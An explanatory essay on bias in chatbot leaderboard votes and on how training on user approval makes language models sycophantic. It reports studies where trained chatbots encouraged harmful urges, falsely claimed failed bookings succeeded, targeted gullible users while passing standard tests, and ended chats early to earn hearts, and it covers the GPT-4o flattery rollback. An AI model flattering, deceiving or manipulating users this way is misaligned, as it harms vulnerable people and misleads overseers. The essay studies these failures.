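The correction assumes that voters should ignore length. This is reasonable when a model pads a two-line reply to fill a page. But a model that works through a maths problem step by step will write more and also get the right answer more often. Voters who cared only about correctness would then prefer longer answers, and the fitted length coefficient would be positive even though nobody was biased.

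A 62% win rate for the longer answer could mean that length sways voters or that longer answers are better, and the votes would look the same in both cases. Setting the length term to zero gives the right ranking in the first case but underrates the more careful model in the second. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. More votes would make the length coefficient more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

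Tone has the same problem. In the raw votes, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for negative answers, with prompts like "Roast me". An insulting answer to such a prompt is a good one, so correcting for its tone would penalise the model for following instructions.

The correction can also do too little, because it covers only measured features. The paid raters described earlier overlooked errors in confident answers, and Arena's tone categories don't measure confidence. A model whose answers sounded certain without being long, cheerful or full of headings would keep the whole advantage of sounding certain.

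I would expect both errors in any real ranking, and they needn't cancel.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Researchers could separate the effect of style from that of substance by rewriting an answer to change only its style, then showing voters both versions in random order. Since the content is the same, anything other than an even split of votes would be due to style.

Formatting is fairly easy to change on its own, because a program can strip out headings and bold text without changing the words. But detecting a small effect takes many votes. If lists have the effect that LMSYS estimated, the version with one more unit of them would win 50.8% of the time, and it would take about 15,600 votes for that lead over 50% to be twice its standard error. An effect as large as the one for length would be clear in 1,000 votes.

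Length is harder to isolate, because extra words usually add information. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji came close by asking crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. They rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is good evidence that judges can rank a false answer above a merely brief one, but it doesn't isolate length, because a shortened answer also loses information that the reader may have wanted. The hidden instructions in Hosking's study had a similar flaw, since telling a model to sound cautious sometimes made its answers worse.

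Experimental results are also harder to generalise. Researchers may not pad an answer the way a real model does, and voters who see two versions of the same text may notice formatting they would normally ignore. Statistical adjustment uses the votes a site already has on real questions, but it relies on assumptions about what caused them. A site could sensibly combine the two methods by measuring the effect of style in a small experiment and using that estimate in the full ranking, instead of a coefficient fitted to the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, but the 2025 update on tone was still observational.

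Arena has launched a leaderboard that combines human preference with factual accuracy. This should help when a longer answer wins votes despite being wrong, but it doesn't help determine whether a correct answer is too long.

### Taking length out of a reward model

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't correct the reward models that developers train on the same votes, so RLHF can still make a language model longer-winded.

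*ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to separate length from quality inside the reward model. It replaces the model's usual single output with two, one for length and one for quality, which share the rest of the network. Training makes the sum of the two outputs predict raters' choices, as in the usual Bradley–Terry method. It also adds penalties that push the length output to correlate with answer length and the quality output not to, and another that keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer keeps only the quality output.

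Suppose the two outputs for a pair of answers are as follows.

| | Quality output | Length output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Shorter answer | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The sum predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 62% of the time, and they may well do so. But during RLHF, the language model receives only the quality output, which is 0.2 higher for the shorter answer.

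The researchers reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the language models they trained with it. The method relies on a stricter form of the assumption behind Arena's style control. If good answers to hard questions tend to be longer, a quality score with no correlation to length must leave out some of what made them good.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the 2025 study that found reward models favoring features people slightly disliked, tried a counterfactual method instead. The researchers used a language model to rewrite existing answers so that each new version exaggerated one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They then compared how reward models and people chose between the original and rewritten answers.

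To correct the models, the researchers added artificial comparisons to the training data in which the answer with the exaggerated style feature was rejected, then trained the models further. An ordinary dataset might contain 60 pairs in which the winner has more jargon and 40 in which it has less. Adding pairs in which the jargon-heavy answer loses removes this correlation, so the model can no longer predict the winner by counting technical terms.

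| Average over the features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's choices that disagreed with people's | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between the model and people in how often they chose the exaggerated answer | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

The extra training halved the models' excess preference for these features and left their performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, about the same. The models' choices still differed from people's on almost a third of the pairs. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because people disagree with each other about style.

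This method has an advantage over ODIN because it compares two versions of an answer to the same prompt, so it doesn't require quality to be unrelated to length across all prompts. A long, correct proof can still score higher than a short, wrong one. But someone has to choose the features in advance and decide that more of them makes an answer worse. The rewriting model may also damage the content while adding the jargon, and then the reward model learns partly from the damage.

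### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

All of these corrections treat voters' standards as fixed. People who used a chatbot in 2023 may expect much more of one now, so a developer who sees approval fall can't tell whether the product got worse or its users became harder to please.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated these explanations by looking at models that hadn't changed. They took Chatbot Arena's public voting log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only votes comparing two "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that a company had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models whose files anyone could download. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs.

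Their main measure was how often voters pressed "both are bad". They assume each voter has a minimum acceptable quality. If two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10 and the voter's minimum is 4, the voter picks the first. If the minimum rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself at other times, so that better models joining the site couldn't affect the result.

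| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| A vote for one answer | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of votes for one answer | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

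The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that chose an answer. That share barely moved in 2024. Its total change was close to zero, with a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points either way. Over the same months, voters rejected both answers more and more often, which added about 14 points to the share of "both are bad" votes. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and then levelled off. The evidence that rankings are stable therefore comes mainly from 2024, which has 92% of the votes.

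Voters' standards roughly kept up with the models' improvement. Across the whole site, "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so voters seemed about as satisfied as before. Over the same period, the models improved enough that a typical August 2024 model would be expected to score 78% against a typical May 2023 model, counting ties as half.

Stricter voting alone could make two models seem to converge, even if their order stays the same. This is because many rankings, including the one Chen and colleagues used to decide which model was stronger, count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. With the average shares in their data, the stronger model's overall win rate is about 60.7% (0.639 × 66.7% + 0.361 × 50%). If 14 points of votes move from choosing an answer to rejecting both, it falls to 58.3%, and the model's Bradley–Terry lead shrinks by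 about a fifth, from 0.43 to 0.34.

### Prompts, servers and the website

Other things could have changed besides the voters. People may have started asking harder questions, companies may have run the same model with different settings, and the site changed its voting page 56 times. Chen and colleagues reran the analysis to allow for each of these.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
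|---|---|
| All votes, no adjustment | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for language, difficulty and other features of the conversation | 1.57 points |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 points |
| Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 points |
| Last week removed, when traffic surged | 1.56 points |

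The rise was positive in all 28 reported versions and statistically significant in 27. The true monthly figure could easily be nearer 1 than 1.7, since the stricter tests tend to give smaller numbers.

The correction is still weakest for prompts. The log contains no text, only labels such as "complex" or "maths", so questions could have become more demanding in ways the labels miss. All the measured features together explain about 2% of the variation in verdicts on a given pair. The researchers estimate that prompt features would have to explain about 23% to erase the trend, if the unmeasured features were as strongly related to it as the measured ones. That is a large share for a single click, though not impossible.

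Server settings are also hard to rule out completely. Only eight of the 40 frozen models with enough data to check kept a stable answer length. The other 32 may have changed slightly in behavior while keeping the same name.

### Following the same voter

Votes can become harsher on average without any one voter becoming harsher. If a site's voters reject 10% of pairs and are gradually replaced by voters who reject 30%, the overall rejection rate triples.

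Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing voters with their own earlier votes. Among the 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, after accounting for which models each voter saw. If new voters had caused the whole trend, this figure would have been near zero.

A returning voter might still have happened to see pairs they disliked. The strictest version therefore compared votes by the same person on the same pair of models, cast more than a month apart. The rise was 2.30 points a month, with a wide margin of error of about 1.3 points either way because this version used only 11,642 votes.

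People who joined later were also stricter from the start. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter joined. These voters had no earlier votes on the site to learn from, so they must have arrived with stricter standards or been a different sort of person from the early enthusiasts.

The voter codes come from internet addresses, so one code can cover a whole office, and one person can have several. The long-term voters are also unusual, because they make up 6% of codes but cast 29% of the votes. I find the within-voter result persuasive anyway, because it agrees with the newcomers' results and the two have different weaknesses.

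One impressive answer also didn't make people harsher in the next vote. Chatbot Arena chooses the models at random, and voters who had seen a stronger model in their previous comparison were, if anything, slightly less likely to vote "both are bad". This fits a standard that rises slowly with experience. The data can't show whether voters came to expect more from an answer or got better at spotting faults, since either would lead to the same vote.

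### Using unchanged models as a reference

If standards rise for every model at once, a developer can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the change measured on others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one frozen model's pairs rose from 12% in January to 20% in June, while the share on pairs without that model rose by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points from the 8-point rise leaves 1 point that might be related to the model itself.

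Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how much stricter voters had become in each month, using only pairs without that model. They then subtracted these month effects from the model's own results.

| | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in "both are bad" per month | 1.40 points | 0.19 points |
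| Models with a significant rise | 17 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Models with a significant fall | Not reported | 1 of 18 |

The subtraction removed about 86% of the average trend. Without it, a company watching these numbers would have concluded that 17 unchanged models were getting worse.

The method removes any effect shared by all the models, whether it comes from voters' standards, harder prompts or something else. This helps a developer check whether one product has got worse, but it also means that the drop from 1.40 to 0.19 isn't further evidence that voters' standards caused the rise.

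A product team could do something similar by keeping a small random share of users on an old version of the model. If thumbs-up rates fall by 5 points for both versions, the current one probably hasn't deteriorated. Some users would get worse answers for the sake of the measurement, which a company may not like. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, in which people judge the same saved prompts and answers at regular intervals, so the questions can't change either.

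Feedback used for training has the same problem. Users in 2024 may have given a thumbs-down to an answer that would have earned a thumbs-up in 2023, so a dataset that pools ratings from both years mixes different standards. Choices between two answers seem much safer to pool. Whether the older ratings need correcting depends on their use, because a developer who wants to satisfy today's users may prefer today's stricter labels.

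### Predicting votes with AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before enough people have voted on it. The company trained a reward model on millions of past votes and uses it to cast votes in people's place. Arena describes four steps:

1. Take a real prompt and its two answers from the live site.
2. Replace one of the answers with one from the new model.
3. Have the reward model score both, and turn the gap into a fractional vote.
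4. Combine these votes with people's votes on other models to calculate the new model's score.

The fractional vote is also calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of 0.5 counts as 62% of a vote for the leading answer and 38% for the other.

Arena says the last step follows "the exact same Arena ranking methodology" as human votes. This implies that AutoEval corrects for style wherever the ordinary ranking does, which is possible because a program can measure the length and formatting of both answers. But Arena's account doesn't mention the style, position or same-organisation terms, so it leaves unclear how they apply to predicted votes.

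Correcting a reward model's predicted votes with coefficients from people's votes could remove too little of the length bias. If the length coefficient is 0.25 in people's votes but 0.40 in the predicted votes, subtracting the human figure leaves 0.15, or about 26 points for a model that writes one unit more than its opponents. For position, the same method could correct too much. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it should not favor the left side. Correcting for people's preference for the left would then adjust for a bias that isn't in the predicted votes, and would favor whichever model was on the right.

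A test by Arena suggests that errors like these are usually small. Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The ranking correlated with the one from live votes at over 0.98, and most scores fell within the live scores' margins of error. When two models' true scores were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked them correctly over 90% of the time.

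That test measures how well AutoEval reproduces the human ranking, including its faults. If voters reward confident mistakes and the reward model has learned to do the same, the two rankings will agree closely and both will be wrong.

Arena doesn't describe using unchanged models to correct for rising standards. It says human preferences are "a moving target", and that training has to balance many old votes against recent ones that reflect current expectations. It labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough people have voted, so a reward model that reflects outdated preferences should affect a new model's score only temporarily.

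## Training models on user approval

Bias in user votes distorts a leaderboard's rankings, and when the votes are used as training data, it also changes what the model writes. If users slightly favor flattery, training on their votes makes the model flatter them more, including in ways that were too rare for the original labels to cover.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest example. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, the answers are otherwise equally good, and the reward model gives flattering ones a tiny bonus. The developer will keep a flattering answer whenever the model writes at least one. With four answers per prompt, 59% of the answers kept flatter the user (1 − 0.8⁴), and with 16 answers, 97% do. Halving the bonus wouldn't help, because only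 the order of the scores matters. Real answers differ in quality, so flattery would spread more slowly.

Strong selection can favor a behaviour that earns less on average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user's mistake and earn 1 point each. The other half agree with the mistake, and 90% of these earn nothing, but 10% are charming enough to earn 3 points each.

| Answers written per prompt | Winning answers that agree with the mistake |
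|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

Agreeing answers score 0.3 points on average, so choosing the best of four answers makes the model more honest. But a batch of 64 almost always contains a charming answer, which the reward model scores at 3 points, higher than any correction. Choosing the best of 64 therefore raises the share of charming answers from 5% of the output to nearly all of it. Because these answers were rare in the original output, raters would have compared few of them, and the 3-point score may be little better than a guess. The labels become less accurate as training moves the model towards answers that were rare when the labels were collected.

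*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests real reward models on factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The effect on a product therefore depends partly on which prompts its users send.

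### An early simulation with vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. Another language model played the user and rated the answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method for single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

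| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | The chatbot after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouraged the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | Claimed that the booking had worked, or discouraged the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Left out the drawbacks |
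| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed even with extreme views |

The researchers designed these users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people do so, but it shows how easily such rewards can undo safety training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users reward harmful answers. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, so the chatbot could use other clues to identify them.

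A particular risk of learning from users is that the model learns to target the weaknesses of individual users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user's messages, however, can reveal loneliness, political views or a wish for reassurance, and training can teach the model to adapt its behaviour to those clues. Paid raters who hold the conversations themselves, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, give the model some of the same information.

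The researchers tried two main ways to prevent the harm. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little for the therapy conversations even when it made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot began steering users away from booking instead of claiming that failed bookings had worked. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

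Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

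OpenAI has given two accounts of the cause. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, lists several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem in combination.

One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

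A new reward can weaken an old one by taking a larger share of the total. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 2 points more. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights in either account, or a comparison with the thumbs reward removed. The incident is consistent with approval training causing sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the thumbs reward caused.

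The update did well in most checks before release. OpenAI reports that its offline tests generally looked good, and that a small A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, suggested that people liked the new model. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, a model trained on these ratings will probably also do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B test had little chance of catching this mistake.

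Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

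In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Later in 2025, OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. In that statement, OpenAI did not say whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward or, if so, how much they count.

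### Hearts as a reward at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a live experiment that varied only the weight given to user approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot add hearts to only about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million answers sampled so that 10% had one. They treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, even if the user had liked it.

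They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' labels. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to them at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
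|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training increased the number of hearts users gave. The largest gain was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128, an increase of about 28% (95% interval: 19% to 37%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. With the smaller weight, the interval for the gain was about 1% to 19%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

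The paper's introduction describes the models as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Users tend not to reward refusals, even correct ones, so the heart model sometimes gave good refusals lower scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by at most 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A friendlier tone may be an improvement in those conversations, but it's weak evidence that the answers were more useful elsewhere.

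The goodbyes were a clearer fault. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the models asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes tried to end conversations too soon. In one example, a model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row.

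Goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain in hearts, though. If an answer with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Meta's researchers suggest using it to screen new models, but only alongside tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Screening by its score alone would let through a model that had learned to say goodbye too early, because such a model earns more hearts.

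### When the trained model supplies the answers

Meta's reward model couldn't distinguish users' approval of the word "bye" from their approval of the good conversation before it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study what happens when a model's own answers create this kind of confusion. In ordinary RLHF, the model in training often writes both answers that raters compare. If its better answers share an irrelevant feature, raters who choose them for their quality will also keep selecting that feature.

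The researchers deliberately built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of the model's answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning AI, and the other half gave harmful advice without mentioning it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-ranked answer, as the chosen one, with the lowest-ranked, as the rejected one. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

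When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. RLHF and direct preference optimization then each raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%, while also improving the answers.

Hahm and colleagues ran a survey to check that people would label the answers in the same way. They recruited 20 participants on Prolific, each of whom read four answers to each of 50 prompts and picked the best and the worst. Participants were asked to favor helpful, accurate and harmless answers. The researchers dropped seven responses in which a participant picked the same answer as both best and worst, which left 993.

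| Best answer | Worst answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI | Doesn't | 36.05% |
| Doesn't | Mentions AI | 1.31% |
| Both mention AI | | 4.23% |
| Neither mentions AI | | 58.41% |

That is about 358 responses against 13, so human labels would contain nearly the same pattern as GPT-4.1's. The answers that didn't mention AI were deliberately bad, so this isn't evidence that people like reading about AI. The participants did what the researchers asked, but a model trained on their labels would still have learned the wrong lesson. Only one person judged each prompt, so the survey can't measure how often people agreed. The researchers also didn't train a model on these labels.

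The planted link between quality and habit was extreme, but a weaker one also had an effect. When answers mentioning AI were only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When both kinds were equally good, the share didn't rise. The researchers also used the biased labels to train two other models without the link. The share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, so biased labels alone had a much smaller effect than using a model whose good answers all share a habit.

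Three reward model designs meant to resist misleading features all still favored answers that mentioned AI. Two of them limited the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%, but the resulting models beat the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third design, the resulting model beat the original over 90% of the time, but every answer mentioned AI. Collecting new labels on the updated model's answers slowed the growth in AI mentions by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

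Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this happens in ordinary training. A case at OpenAI suggests that something similar can happen, although it didn't involve user votes. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that named such creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

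Mentions of goblins also rose in training samples that didn't use the personality. OpenAI found many answers containing goblins in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, which are then used to train the model further. The company removed the reward and filtered the data. A slight increase in flattery could pass through the same loop unnoticed because it is harder to search for than goblins.

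### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give approval less weight | A live test at Meta |
| Combine it with other rewards | Used at Meta, but with no version for comparison |
| Penalise agreement with mistakes | A mathematical proof and an earlier experiment |
| Measure satisfaction later | A correlation with returning users |
| Block release on a sycophancy test | OpenAI's commitment, with no published results |

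Limiting the weight on user approval has the best evidence. At Meta, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the gain in hearts to about a third of its previous size and the loss in helpfulness to about a quarter. It also prevented the repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as in the baseline. A developer would need to repeat the test for each product, because the right weight depends on what its users reward and how strong the other rewards are.

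Combining approval with other rewards makes sense, and OpenAI believes that its primary reward had been limiting sycophancy. But all three of Meta's versions included rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse the model would have been without them. When the rewards are combined in a weighted sum, a charming answer can also score well even if it's unhelpful. Meta's researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which would prevent this, but they haven't tested it.

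A more targeted approach is to reduce the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, answers that endorsed a mistake earned 0.12 more reward than the others, and training raised their share from 20% to about 45%. A penalty of 0.12 would keep the share at 20%, but it wouldn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

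The researchers haven't trained a model with this exact penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score. The method needs software that can detect both agreement and user error. Both are hard to detect when a belief is only implied, and training may produce answers that flatter the user without triggering the penalty.

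The same paper suggests that having people rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models, because they may believe the mistakes in those prompts. Nobody has tested this by comparing models trained on users' ratings with models trained on outsiders' ratings. If the paper is right, asking outsiders to check some of the users' favourite answers would help, but it would mean paying raters again.

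Measuring satisfaction later could catch advice that users like at first but that then fails. Meta's researchers compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up, and 7% lower for a similar increase in thumbs-down. These are only correlations, and the paper doesn't report whether training on heart reactions brought more users back.

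People may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so retention has some of the same bias as hearts. Delaying the rating helps only if the harm appears before the user gives it. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, some users tried something harmful, enjoyed it, and then rated the chatbot more highly. They might have rated it differently a month later, but long-term results are hard to connect to any one reply.

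A sycophancy test before release would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, because the change was obvious in ordinary use within days. The same test would be less likely to catch a model that flatters only 2% of users, unless it included conversations like theirs. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the prompts used in training, where any targeting should appear. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders rarely have access to those prompts.
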